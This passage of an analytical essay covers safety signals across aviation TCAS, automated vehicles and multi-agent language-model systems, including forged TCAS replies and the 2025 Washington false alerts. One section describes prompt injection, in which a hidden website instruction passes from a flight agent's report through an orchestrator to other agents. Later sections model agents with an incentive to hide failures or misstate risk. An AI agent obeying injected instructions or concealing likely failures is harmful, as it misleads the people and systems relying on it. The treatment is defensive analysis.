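That conclusion would be dangerous in the rare encounters where the aircraft really are about to meet. Michalski and Drozdowski studied encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 ft vertically. After descend RAs, the average vertical gap was 407 ft if the pilot followed the RA, 295 ft if the pilot responded too weakly and 60 ft if the pilot did the opposite. These averages come from only 18 encounters, two of them with opposite responses, so they show a pattern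 but measure the danger only roughly.

There was no such pattern after level-off RAs. After instructions to stop climbing, the average gap was larger when the response counted as opposite (872 ft) than when the pilot followed the RA (615 ft). Many of the responses counted as opposite came late, from crews who levelled off at their assigned altitude, where they would have been safe without the RA.

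Some crews receive no RA at all. In two weeks of data on about 122,000 airline flights, TCAS was out of service on 1.4%. On another 0.6%, it was in a mode that shows nearby traffic but issues no RAs. Michalski and Drozdowski attribute this mostly to crews selecting the wrong setting. Because the display still shows traffic, a crew might not notice the mistake.

### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus has connected TCAS to the autopilot so the aircraft can fly the RA itself. This mode arms when TCAS issues a traffic advisory and engages if an RA follows. It then aims for a vertical speed 200 ft per minute inside the range the RA allows, and heads back towards the selected altitude once the conflict is over. The pilot can take over at any time.

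SESAR JU's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from a European air traffic research partnership, simulated the effect of equipping every aircraft with TCAS to respond automatically to resolution advisories (RAs). Its main measure is the risk ratio, the collision risk with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it. In the baseline, 20% of pilots ignored their RAs and the rest responded perfectly, giving a risk ratio of 32.3%.

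| Who flies the RA | RAs ignored | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 20% | 32.3% |
| Autopilot, 4-second delay | 20% | 30.9% |
| Autopilot, 4-second delay, on half of aircraft | Only on the other half | 22.0% |
| Autopilot, 4-second delay | None | 12.5% |
| Autopilot, 7-second delay | 20% | 38.6% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from carrying out RAs that pilots would have ignored, and little comes from flying them more precisely. If crews disabled the automatic response as often as they previously ignored RAs, the risk would hardly change. An autopilot that responds slowly would be worse than a pilot who responds promptly, and SESAR JU recommends a delay of no more than four seconds.

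The real gain may be smaller than the simulated one, because by the second radar method, pilots ignored or opposed about 10% of resolution advisories (RAs), not 20%. But the simulation also left out some of the gain, because its baseline assumed that every pilot who responded did so perfectly. In fact, 31% of real responses were weak, and an autopilot would correct those too.

Automatic compliance with RAs can create extra work for controllers. In one simulated encounter, the aircraft passed 1,000 ft apart when one crew ignored its RA and kept to the controller's plan. When the autopilot followed every RA, they passed 850 ft apart and did not cross in height as the controller had intended. Both outcomes were safe, but the controller would have had to revise the plan in the second case.

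Crews seem willing to let the autopilot follow RAs. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* (2021) reports that they left it on in 91% of RAs, based on more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 airliners. At the European rate, that many eight-hour flights would produce only about 160 RAs, so the percentage is based on fairly few events. Airbus also sells the system. In its older models, the A320 family and the A330, only slightly more than 30% of aircraft had the function switched on, although many others already had the necessary equipment.

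Airbus cites the radar study for a compliance rate of 58.7%, rather than 38% or 55%. The 58.7% figure matches the second method's results for airline and cargo flights combined, excluding business jets and military aircraft.

A second Airbus function prevents some needless RAs. If a traffic advisory appears when the aircraft is close to its assigned altitude, the autopilot slows the climb or descent early so that TCAS no longer predicts a conflict. This might also improve compliance in the long run, because a larger share of the RAs crews received would be about a real danger.

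### Corrections that language-model agents ignore

Unlike a distracted pilot, a language-model agent reads every message it is given, but it can still fail to act on a warning. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes 7,300 runs in which groups of agents answered questions or wrote code. The agents exchanged answers and arguments and could revise their answers in each round. The groups got 3,543 tasks wrong, and the main analysis covers the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round.

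In 94.9% of these failures, the group did not correct or recover from a mistake. To check whether successful groups simply made fewer mistakes, the researchers compared the failures with 500 successful runs, 91.2% of which also contained at least one error.

| Problem | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to correct or recover | 37% | 94% |
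| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so the difference lay in what the agents did after an error. Part of that difference is true by definition, because a run that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered. A more informative finding is that once a group of agents had misunderstood the question, further rounds often reinforced the misunderstanding.

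An agent that warns the others they are wrong usually starts in a minority. Across six sets of questions, an initially correct minority failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of runs and succeeded in 5.8%. The gap was largest for ethical judgements (28.8% versus 1.9%) and nearly disappeared for one set of questions that required combining facts from several documents (12.3% versus 9.9%).

In these runs the majority started out wrong 61% of the time, which weakens the case for following it. Only about a third of the wrong majorities recovered during discussion, while about one in eleven of those that began with the right answer lost it.

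Groups of seven agents failed about as often as groups of three, and they were more likely to suppress a correct minority. Putting one agent in charge made groups change their minds back and forth less often, but did not significantly reduce failures. Giving agents a search tool helped most, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-document questions.

These results suggest that a failure signal is more useful if it comes with something the receiver can check. Suppose the flight agent in the Helsinki example books the wrong week, and the hotel, spa and snowmobile agents copy its dates. If a fifth agent then warns that the dates are wrong, the other four will contradict it, but their agreement isn't extra evidence because three of them copied the first. If the warning includes the traveller's original request, the orchestrator can check the dates against it instead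 of counting votes.

An agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for such evidence. In the study, agents grew more confident over the rounds even when their answers were wrong, so a confident majority could outweigh a hesitant but correct warning.

Timing also matters. After a group had agreed too early, its agents were 1.6 times as likely as those in comparable runs to ignore a correction, and 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result. A warning may therefore be more likely to work if it comes before the agents see one another's answers. The researchers trained a monitor that predicts early agreement one round in advance, with an AUROC of 0.75. They did not test whether groups that received its warnings did better.

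The agents in these runs used open-weight models, some of them small, and current models may be better at accepting corrections. The messages were also arguments about answers, not announcements that an agent or a tool had broken down. A report that a payment service is offline may be easier to accept than a claim that everyone has misread the question, because the report doesn't contradict anyone's reasoning.

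### When many systems call at once

A receiver that acts correctly on each message can still fail if too many arrive together. Failures often share a cause, such as a power cut or a software fault, so messages about them tend to arrive in bursts. During San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, Waymo robotaxis sent remote staff so many requests to confirm decisions at dark traffic lights that some of the cars stood still in traffic while waiting for a reply.

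Suppose, for example, that ten people answer requests from robotaxis and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day, 12 requests arrive each minute. During a power cut, the number rises to 32. The queue then grows by 12 a minute, and after ten minutes 120 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits six minutes for an answer. Even if requests then return to normal, the staff need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog. If the waiting cars block other robotaxis, these may call for help too and lengthen the queue.

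The company could hire enough people for the worst day, but in this example ten of the 16 would be idle on a normal day. Cutting unnecessary requests by 40% would also keep the queue from growing. Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, which suggests many confirmations would not have changed what the car did. The company afterwards announced a software update for its whole fleet.

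A single message about the shared cause could replace many individual ones. If the fleet's control centre told every car that the signals in a district had lost power, the cars would have less need to ask about each junction.

An orchestrator would face the same problem if 200 agents depended on one payment service and it went down. If a language model took three seconds to read and answer each failure report, the last agent would wait ten minutes. Ordinary software could group the reports by error code and send the orchestrator one message that the service is down, with a list of the 200 affected tasks. But the grouping must not hide a different fault. If one agent had also charged a customer twice, the software would need to send that report separately, before the rest.

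## Forged and mistaken signals

Anyone who can send a message that makes others brake, climb or stop has some control over them. A false hazard message could slow traffic on a motorway, and false signals from a nonexistent aircraft could make a crew abandon a landing. Forged messages have more effect when receivers obey reliably. An autopilot connected to the collision-avoidance system TCAS would follow a resolution advisory (RA) against a forged aircraft as promptly as one against a real aircraft.

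A receiver often can't tell a forged signal from a mistaken one. A car with a faulty position sensor and one with tampered software may broadcast the same wrong position.

### False aircraft on certified equipment

TCAS has no authentication, so it treats any correctly formatted reply as coming from a real aircraft. For years, attempts to forge replies failed largely because of timing. TCAS works out distance from how long a reply takes, so a transmitter several kilometres away can imitate a nearby aircraft only by answering faster than a real transponder would.

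*On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory attack that used about $10,000 of equipment to make a certified TCAS unit respond to a false aircraft. In 200 trials with the false aircraft stationary, traffic advisories appeared within ten seconds and resolution advisories (RAs) within 20. The paper gives a maximum range of 4.2 km. An airliner at cruising speed covers that distance in about 16 seconds, which would give the forger a roughly 80% chance of causing an RA.

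The 4.2 km distance was calculated from the speed of the replies, because the radios were inside a shielded enclosure. No other equipment was using the frequency. Near an airport, a forger would have to pick out one aircraft's signals from many others, transmit with enough power and know how the target was moving.

The team also showed that a forger could switch off RAs by imitating a ground station's command, which would cause missed warnings instead of false alarms.

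The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), published an advisory on both weaknesses, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on 21 January 2025. It rates the severity of suppressed RAs at 8.2 out of 10 and of false aircraft at 6.1. Operators can remove the more severe weakness by moving to ACAS X or a newer transponder standard. CISA had no mitigation for false aircraft, but it considered both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory and had received no reports of either.

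Adding authentication to TCAS would be difficult. A unit that ignored every aircraft that could not prove its identity might miss a real collision threat from one with older equipment, but if it kept accepting older equipment, a forger could pretend to have it. The protection would be complete only once almost every aircraft had been upgraded, and even the modest version 7.1 update took years to reach the whole fleet.

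Longo and colleagues therefore prefer checks that each aircraft can make alone. An aircraft can measure the vertical angle at which a reply arrives, because a signal coming up from the ground cannot belong to an aircraft overhead. It can also measure the Doppler shift, the small change in frequency caused by movement, and compare it with the speed at which the other aircraft seems to be approaching. A forger would then have to imitate the physical signal as well as the message.

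### Washington, 1 March 2025

Less than six weeks after the advisory, TCAS began warning crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport about an aircraft none of them could see. One crew reported "something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). A collision near the same airport had killed 67 people in January.

A letter of 14 April from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) reports ten resolution advisories (RAs) and three abandoned landings in the first week of March, and its count includes Coast Guard aircraft. Public data for 1 March show RAs on eight aircraft over about three hours, and the same three abandoned landings.

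Officials blamed interference from government equipment. At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone technology in the frequency band that TCAS uses. The FAA had warned them not to, according to Funk's *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts* (2025). When Cruz asked whether this account was accurate, the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, said it was (FlightGlobal).

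The House letter adds that the FAA analyzed radio signals and traced the alerts to Secret Service equipment at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment for certain frequencies and with filters, but it told congressional staff that the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside those terms without giving notice.

The Secret Service denied involvement, telling FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area that day. The Navy did not respond. The denial covers testing, but the letter describes an "activation" and includes the question of whether it was a test or a response to a possible drone. Both statements could be true if the agency was using the equipment against a suspected threat. The official explanation has not changed much since. Shepardson (2026) repeated it for Reuters in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC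 flights in 2025* and put the number of affected flights at a dozen or more.

Longo, Ratto and colleagues, in *Unknown Target*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in 2026, infer that a transmitter on the ground injected false aircraft. They studied 110 messages in which the affected aircraft had broadcast their RAs:

- In 106 of them, the intruder's altitude was 2,300 ft. The other four, all from one aircraft, gave 2,500 ft, probably because of transmission errors.
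- The intruder always appeared to have an old type of transponder that gives no unique address.
- Its median distance was 370 m, yet no crew saw it in reasonable visibility and controllers had no sign of it on radar.
- The reported distances did not fit any single fixed position. Either the intruder moved along with each airliner, or the distances were false.

The researchers rule out faulty equipment because aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, behaved alike. In a laboratory, they made a transmitter seem 1.9 km closer than it was, which would be enough to cause alerts like those in Washington.

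In *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, an analysis from the aircraft-tracking company Aireon, Hoag and Sirigu found the same constant altitude. They were more cautious about the cause, saying the data could not show whether the intruder was airborne or a transmitter on the ground.

The constant altitude is the best evidence for injection. Random radio noise would be unlikely to produce the same altitude repeatedly on eight aircraft, so something was probably sending well-formed replies. But the altitude doesn't show who sent them or whether the sender meant to deceive anyone. Longo and colleagues go further than the data require when they call the events consistent with a deliberate cyberattack.

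The two explanations may also overlap. Longo and colleagues point out that a counter-drone system could in principle keep aircraft out of a protected area by showing them traffic that isn't there. Government equipment could then have produced the false aircraft, either by design or because its settings were poorly chosen. The researchers also raise the possibility that a hostile state placed a transmitter near a sensitive site to cast suspicion on the government, but they offer no evidence for this.

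### Finding the source from the victims' broadcasts

The RA broadcasts helped reconstruct events and could also help locate the transmitter. When the intruder has an old transponder, an RA broadcast includes the intruder's altitude, distance and rough direction. TCAS measures the direction from the incoming signal, so the reported direction points approximately towards the transmitter even if the distance is false.

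Longo and colleagues combined these directions as follows:

1. They discarded directions that disagreed with most of the others. About a third of the Washington readings were outliers.
2. They scattered 1,000 possible transmitter positions around the area that the first usable broadcast suggested.
3. After each further broadcast, they gave more weight to positions that fitted it, allowing for errors in direction and for distances that were too short.
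4. They turned the weighted positions into a map of where the transmitter was likely to be.

In simulations of the suspected type of forgery, the median error in locating the source was 855 m. For Washington, the most likely position of the source was 892 m from the centre of a small zone of restricted airspace. This fits the FAA's finding that the source was at a government site close to the approach path.

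The method could have given controllers a search area within an hour, while the alerts were still going on. After reports from two aircraft, it had narrowed the location to about 4.3 km². But that is a 33% confidence region, so by the method's own estimate the transmitter was more likely to be outside it. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, a 95% region would cover about 32 km².

The calculation assumes a single, stationary transmitter. In simulations where the transmitter moved, the median region grew from about 5 km² to 155 km², so investigators would probably notice that the assumption was wrong. The researchers want RA broadcasts to include distance and direction for every kind of transponder. They also propose broadcasting traffic advisories, which would provide more and earlier readings.

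### Signed messages between vehicles

V2X messages are harder for an outsider to forge because the sender signs each one. The car's radio uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the message. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate from an authority the receiver trusts. If anyone alters the message on the way, the check fails. The certificate also lists which messages its holder may send, so an ordinary car cannot pass itself off as a roadside unit.

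A permanent certificate would let anyone with a few roadside receivers follow a car around a city. Cars therefore sign their messages with short-lived certificates, called pseudonyms, that do not name the vehicle, and switch between them. One authority knows the car's long-term identity and confirms that it is entitled to pseudonyms, and another issues them without learning which car they are for. European policy lets a car hold up to 100 valid pseudonyms at once, each for no more than a week. The main American design provides 20 a week.

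Privacy makes it harder to exclude a bad sender. In the American design, the authorities publish a revocation list containing a value that lets receivers recognise all of a car's later pseudonyms, provided their copy of the list is up to date. European authorities instead refuse to issue the car new pseudonyms, so it can keep sending valid messages until its stock runs out, which could take up to three months.

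Pseudonyms also make it harder to count witnesses. If warnings about an obstacle arrive under three certificates, they may come from three cars or from one compromised car using three of its pseudonyms. Security researchers call the second case a Sybil attack. Giving each car only one valid pseudonym at a time would prevent it but make the car easier to track.

### Checking what a signed message reports

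A valid signature does not prove that a reported hazard is real, because the car signs whatever position, speed or fault its computer supplies. In misbehaviour detection, each receiver checks messages for implausible content and reports suspicious senders to a central authority, which can investigate and revoke their certificates.

Researchers often test detectors on VeReMi, a public dataset of labelled messages from simulated traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses five kinds of false or late message from it, some easier for a receiver to notice than others.

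| Kind of message | What might give it away |
|---|---|
| The same position every time | The reported speed is above zero but the car never moves |
| A new random position every time | The car jumps further than any car could travel |
| A random speed | The speed doesn't match the change in position |
| The true position plus a fixed offset | The movement looks normal, so the receiver needs a map, camera or radar |
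| True content, sent late | The car appears behind where radar detects it |

VeReMi consists of routine safety messages, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a detector can catch false breakdown warnings. A car that fakes a breakdown reports a fixed position and a speed of zero, which are consistent with each other. Only a vehicle that can see the spot could contradict the report, and the European breakdown rules forbid that vehicle from broadcasting a negation.

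Even a very low error rate produces many false accusations. Suppose a car receives ten messages a second from each of 50 others, and its detector wrongly flags one honest message in 1,000. The detector would flag an honest message every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. Waiting for several suspicious messages from the same sender removes most of these errors if they are independent. But a car that loses its satellite signal among tall buildings might send dozens of wrong positions in a row.

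The central authority needs reports from several cars before it revokes a certificate, but someone could forge those reports too. A compromised car with many pseudonyms might repeatedly accuse an honest neighbour and get it excluded.

Detection scores also don't measure how much harm a false message would do. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) notes that F2MD, a widely used test framework, simulates false positions and speeds, replayed messages, flooding and Sybil attacks, but measures detection and reporting instead of how vehicles move. Other frameworks include the vehicle's reaction, but none that the paper reviews compares how a wide range of false European messages would affect traffic. A detector that catches 99% of false messages could still be inadequate if the remaining 1% cause emergency braking.

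A drone simulation gives some idea of how reactions can multiply errors. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) fed drones false satellite positions and counted false conflicts, in which a drone detects a danger that does not exist, and false clearances, in which it wrongly concludes that its path is safe.

| System, at 200 drones per km² under severe spoofing | False clearances | False conflicts |
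|---|---|---|
| Plans in advance only | 16,096 | 9,970 |
| Also reacts in flight, without messages between drones | 44,551 | 48,704 |

Reacting in flight nearly tripled the false clearances and produced almost five times as many false conflicts. The researchers' preferred system lets drones exchange messages but avoids aggressive manoeuvres when the data are doubtful. At 50 drones per km², it limited the growth in errors and kept traffic moving. The error figures are raw counts, not rates, and a drone that makes more decisions has more chances to be wrong. They still suggest that quick reactions are a liability when based on false information.

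### Identity and injected instructions among AI agents

Language-model agents can prove their identity with ordinary web security. In A2A, an encrypted connection shows the client which internet domain it has reached, and the client identifies itself with credentials such as an access token. A developer can also sign the Agent Card, which lists an agent's skills, so that others can check who issued the card and whether anyone has changed it.

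None of this shows that the agent can do what the card promises. V2X authorities issue certificates to equipment that has to meet a common standard, but anyone can register a domain and publish a signed card. The company behind an agent may also replace the underlying model without changing the agent's name. When an agent acts for somebody else, the receiver needs to know which agent it is, whom it represents and what that person has authorised.

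Unlike cars and aircraft, an agent may also mistake part of a status report for a command, a problem known as prompt injection. A language model reads the report as text, along with its own instructions, whereas a TCAS unit can receive only a few kinds of message, all with fixed meanings.

Suppose the flight agent in the Helsinki example searches a travel website where somebody has hidden an instruction to AI agents. The agent copies the instruction into its status report, and the orchestrator reads the report and passes the instruction on to the hotel and spa agents in its next messages. Authentication can't stop this, because every message comes from a genuine sender over a secure connection.

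A false distress message can spread without any hidden instruction. If an agent falsely reports that the payment service has been hacked, careful agents will stop paying and warn others. Each repetition may look like independent confirmation, especially if agents restate the warning in their own words. If they instead forwarded the original message with its sender's name, receivers could recognise that 20 warnings came from one source.

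Whether a message spreads widely depends on two numbers. If each agent that acts on it passes it to *k* others, and each of those does the same with probability *q*, the number of affected agents tends to grow when

*k* × *q* > 1

If each affected agent sends the message to five others, the threshold for *q* is 20%. When *q* is 30%, each affected agent affects 1.5 more on average. When it is 10%, that average falls to 0.5, and the message typically dies out after affecting about two agents in total. Training models to resist injected instructions lowers *q*, and restricting which agents may contact one another lowers *k*. So a defence that sometimes fails can still prevent an outbreak, though it doesn't prevent the damage that one deceived agent does.

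### How much one message should be able to trigger

Receivers have three main defences against a false message from a trusted sender, and each can weaken the response to a true one.

| Defence | When it works well | When it fails | What it costs a true warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | Several observers have separate evidence | The witnesses copied one another, or one sender has several identities | A wait for more witnesses |
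| Plausibility checks | The receiver can measure something itself | The false message fits everything the receiver can observe | Some real but unusual events look false |
| A limit on the response | A mild or reversible action is enough at first | Only a full response within seconds will help | A weaker reaction to real danger |

Corroboration works best in crowded places. If each of two independent reports has a one in 100 chance of being false, the chance that both are false is one in 10,000. But on a road with 1,000 vehicles an hour, of which 1% have V2X radios, the next vehicle that could confirm a report arrives after six minutes on average. If warnings had to wait for confirmation, drivers would get none during the minutes when a broken-down car is most dangerous.

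Plausibility checks are quicker but rely on the receiver's own sensors, so a car can't use them to verify a hazard beyond a bend. An orchestrator can often check a report directly. If an agent reports that the payment service is down, the orchestrator can send the service a harmless test request and get an answer in seconds.

Limiting the response works well on roads because an early warning doesn't require a drastic reaction. A car could be designed to brake gently on an unverified message, but brake hard only after its own sensors confirm the obstacle. A false warning that makes the car cover 500 m at 80 km/h instead of 120 km/h would delay the passengers by about eight seconds.

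The same limit would work poorly for TCAS. With about 30 seconds left, a hesitant climb may not achieve enough separation, and pilots already respond too weakly to many genuine RAs. As long as false RAs remain very rare, teaching pilots to suspect forgery could cause more harm than forged signals do. It is safer to filter out false aircraft before TCAS issues an RA, for example by checking the angle a signal arrives from, than to ask the crew to judge whether the RA is genuine.

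For AI agents, ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the limit, because an injected instruction could make the model ignore a rule in its prompt. The software might let any agent's message pause a payment, but require the traveller's approval before money goes to a new account. Pauses need limits too, or one false report could halt a whole company. An orchestrator could pause only the tasks that use the payment service, and resume them once its own test request succeeds.

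## Whether senders have reason to tell the truth

Limiting what one message can trigger reduces the damage from a lie but does not remove the reason to lie. A company that owns every agent in a system gains little from deception among them, so it can program them all to report honestly. Agents with different owners may benefit from hiding a fault or announcing a plan they will not follow, and authentication does not prevent this.

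Many messages between AI agents are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send, they do not bind the sender and the receiver cannot verify them. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that such messages can still have value. A sender has a reason to be truthful when a lie would lead the receiver into a mistake that hurts them both.

### Plans that enforce themselves

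Suppose two automated cars from different makers arrive at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. Each does better by crossing first, but waiting is far better than a crash. In each cell, car A's payoff comes first.

| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | −100, −100 | 2, 1 |
| Car A waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Car A announces that it will go first. If car B believes this, its best response is to wait, and car A then does best by going. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing, because the receiver's belief gives the sender a reason to carry out the plan. The message is also self-signaling, meaning the sender benefits from being believed only if the message is true. If car A meant to wait, persuading car B that it was going would leave both cars waiting at the bridge.

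The cars gain nothing if both announce that they are going first. Farrell and Rabin compare this to the "sidewalk shuffle" of two people who keep stepping the same way. They cite experiments on a similar game in which messages from one player seemed to work much better than messages from both. TCAS breaks such ties by comparing aircraft addresses, and cars could break them by letting the one going uphill cross first.

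### A promise worth making either way

The game theorist Robert Aumann described a case in which a promise can be self-committing and still give the receiver no information. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
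| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis promises to hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis earns 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so she has a reason to keep it. But Artemis would make the same promise even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she earns 8 if Calliope goes after the stag and only 7 if they compete for rabbits.

Calliope also needs to be very confident that Artemis will hunt stag before she does so herself. If Artemis hunts stag with probability *q*, Calliope earns an average of 9*q* from hunting stag and 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*) from hunting rabbits, so stag is better only if *q* is above 87.5%.

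Two delivery companies would face the same problem if they had a joint contract that would fail unless both reserved drones for it. A company that secretly kept its drones free would have less competition for other work, because its partner's drones would be reserved and idle.

Aumann argued that talk achieves nothing in this game, while Farrell and Rabin suspected that it would help a lot. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found some support for both views. Talk moved their human players towards the better outcome in simple coordination games, but agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred that the other make a particular choice.

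Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that talk mostly made four small language models play more consistently in games that included a stag hunt. Consistent play is easier to predict, but it doesn't show that a model keeps its promises, because a model can also break them consistently.

### Why a rough warning can be more honest than an exact one

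Owners' interests often partly overlap. For example, an agent's owner may want the client to prepare for a likely failure but also to think the agent slightly more reliable than it is. Crawford and Sobel analysed this kind of conflict in 1982.

Suppose an agent's risk of failure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and its owner would like the client to believe the risk is 10 points lower than it is. Exact reports cannot stay honest, because if the client adds 10 points to correct for the bias, the agent can take off another 10.

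An agent may have no reason to lie if it can report only "low risk" or "high risk", with the boundary at 70%. The client takes "low" to mean 35% on average and "high" to mean 85%. An agent with a 70% risk would like the client to believe 60%, which is halfway between the two. Below 70% the agent does better by reporting "low", and above 70% by reporting "high".

If *b* is the bias as a fraction, the number of honest levels *N* must satisfy

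2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

A bias of one point allows up to seven levels, a bias of 10 points allows two, and a bias of 25 points or more allows no informative message. A message field that let rival companies' agents report a 43% chance of failure would therefore be more precise than their interests support.

### What it costs to admit a likely failure

An agent that admits a likely failure may lose the work. Suppose a task is worth 10 to the agent's owner and has a 30% chance of failing. If the agent warns the client, it loses the task and receives a fee of 1. If it stays silent, it earns 10 when it succeeds and pays a penalty *F* when it fails, so silence is worth

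0.7 × 10 − 0.3*F* = 7 − 0.3*F*

The sender does better by warning only if this is less than 1, so *F* must exceed 20, which is twice the value of the task. When the risk is smaller, the penalty must be much larger.

| Chance of failure | Penalty needed for a warning |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 170 |
| 10% | More than 80 |
| 30% | More than 20 |
| 60% | More than 5 |

These figures assume that the client notices every failure. If it notices only half of them and pays for the rest as if they were successes, the penalty at a 30% risk of failure must exceed 50. Many owners would refuse such terms or be unable to pay, whether the penalty came from a contract or the law. A penalty also cannot make an agent warn of a failure it does not foresee.

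The client can encourage warnings with a much smaller penalty reduction if it lets the agent keep the task. The client can still use the warning, for example to postpone a hotel booking while the agent continues looking for a flight. If a warning loses the owner 1 unit of goodwill, and the client reduces the penalty for announced failures by *D*, the agent gains from warning when 0.3*D* is greater than 1, so a reduction of 3.4 is enough.

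But if warnings cost the owner nothing, the agent will attach one to every task to qualify for the reduction. The client could instead pay for accurate probabilities, using the scoring rule Hathidara used to train a model to forecast its own success. This works only if the forecast doesn't affect who gets the task, because otherwise an agent may accept a worse score to win the work.

### When silence is bad news

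Clients may not need penalties if agents can prove how reliable they are. Grossman and Milgrom each argued in 1981 that when sellers can prove the quality of their goods, buyers should treat silence as bad news, which pushes almost every seller to disclose.

Suppose five agents have success rates of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, and can prove them with signed test records. The client pays more for a higher expected success rate. If no agent publishes its record, the client expects the average, 70%, so the two best agents gain by publishing. The average of the other three is 60%, so the 70% agent publishes as well. That leaves an average of 55%, so the 60% agent publishes too. Only the worst agent stays silent, and the client can infer its success rate from that.

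According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), this result depends on disclosure being free and on the buyer knowing that the seller has the information. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost prevents full disclosure only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing.

In the example, suppose publishing costs an agent as much as it would gain from raising the client's estimate by seven points. If the client takes silence to mean 50%, the 60% agent still publishes, because it gains ten points and comes out three ahead. But if the client expects both the 50% and 60% agents to stay silent, it estimates 55% for a silent agent. Publishing would then gain the 60% agent only five points, so it does better by staying silent. If publishing costs more than ten points, that agent stays silent whatever the client assumes.

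*Information Divergence* analyses a changing quantity that tends to return to its average, so old observations become almost equally uninformative. If receivers can't see an observation's age and certifying it costs senders even a little, senders certify fresh observations and keep quiet about stale ones.

For failure signals, the bigger obstacle is that the client often can't tell whether the agent has any information to disclose. Language-model agents are poor at foreseeing their failures, so a silent agent may be unaware of a coming failure rather than hiding it. The argument applies better to a drone's battery log than to a model's doubts about its own reasoning, which the model can't prove.

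Receivers must also draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment with human players in which senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

### Exploiting a machine that always yields

Honesty can put a sender at a disadvantage even when everyone believes it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study who gives way at crossings. Pedestrians usually hesitate to step in front of a car because its driver might not stop. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university at the time, his model suggests that they could act "with impunity" in front of risk-averse automated cars. This could make cities better for walking, but it would slow the cars and might discourage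 people from using them.

The argument holds only if pedestrians know which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that while automated and human-driven cars share the road, pedestrians may wait because they are unsure which kind is approaching. A sign or radio message identifying a car as automated would remove the protection that this uncertainty gives it.

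In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small automated vehicle. When their paths conflicted, the vehicle chose between full and half speed. It became more likely to yield as they got closer, but was never certain to. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts.

A human operator on board had to make three emergency stops in 540 crossings. The participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive if no operator had been there. This is only weak support for Millard-Ball's prediction, because the stops were few and the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s.

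In theory, a very small threat of collision could deter pedestrians from stepping out in front of a car. Suppose stepping out saves a pedestrian five seconds, and they consider a collision as bad as losing a million seconds. A car that failed to yield once in 200,000 encounters would then remove the advantage of stepping out. But if pedestrians stepped out anyway in a million encounters, such cars would hit about five of them. Soni and Fox suggest that the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close might deter people without collisions.

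Other drivers could take advantage of automated cars that signal their intentions. If a car broadcasts that it brakes for anyone who cuts in, it encourages every driver who receives the message to cut in. The car can avoid this by signaling only once it has decided to brake, which still warns the car behind.

### Announced prices as negotiation

Competitors can also use honest announcements against their customers. In 1992 the US government sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, whose computer system distributed their fares. Airlines could file a fare with a future "first ticket date", when it was supposed to go on sale, but could change or withdraw it before then.

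The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes how airlines allegedly used the dates they filed with their fares to negotiate. One airline would file a fare increase with a future start date. Rivals that agreed filed the same increase with the same date, while others made counterproposals. The airlines kept postponing the date until all the important competitors had matched, and then the fares rose together.

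Airlines could use footnote codes to link one route to another. In April 1989, Delta offered discounts on all its flights between Dallas and Chicago, while American wanted discounts on only a few. According to the department, American responded by filing discounts between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same prices, code and expiry date as its Dallas–Chicago fares. Delta restricted its discounts, and American withdrew the Atlanta ones. Many travellers then paid up to $138 more for a Dallas–Chicago return ticket.

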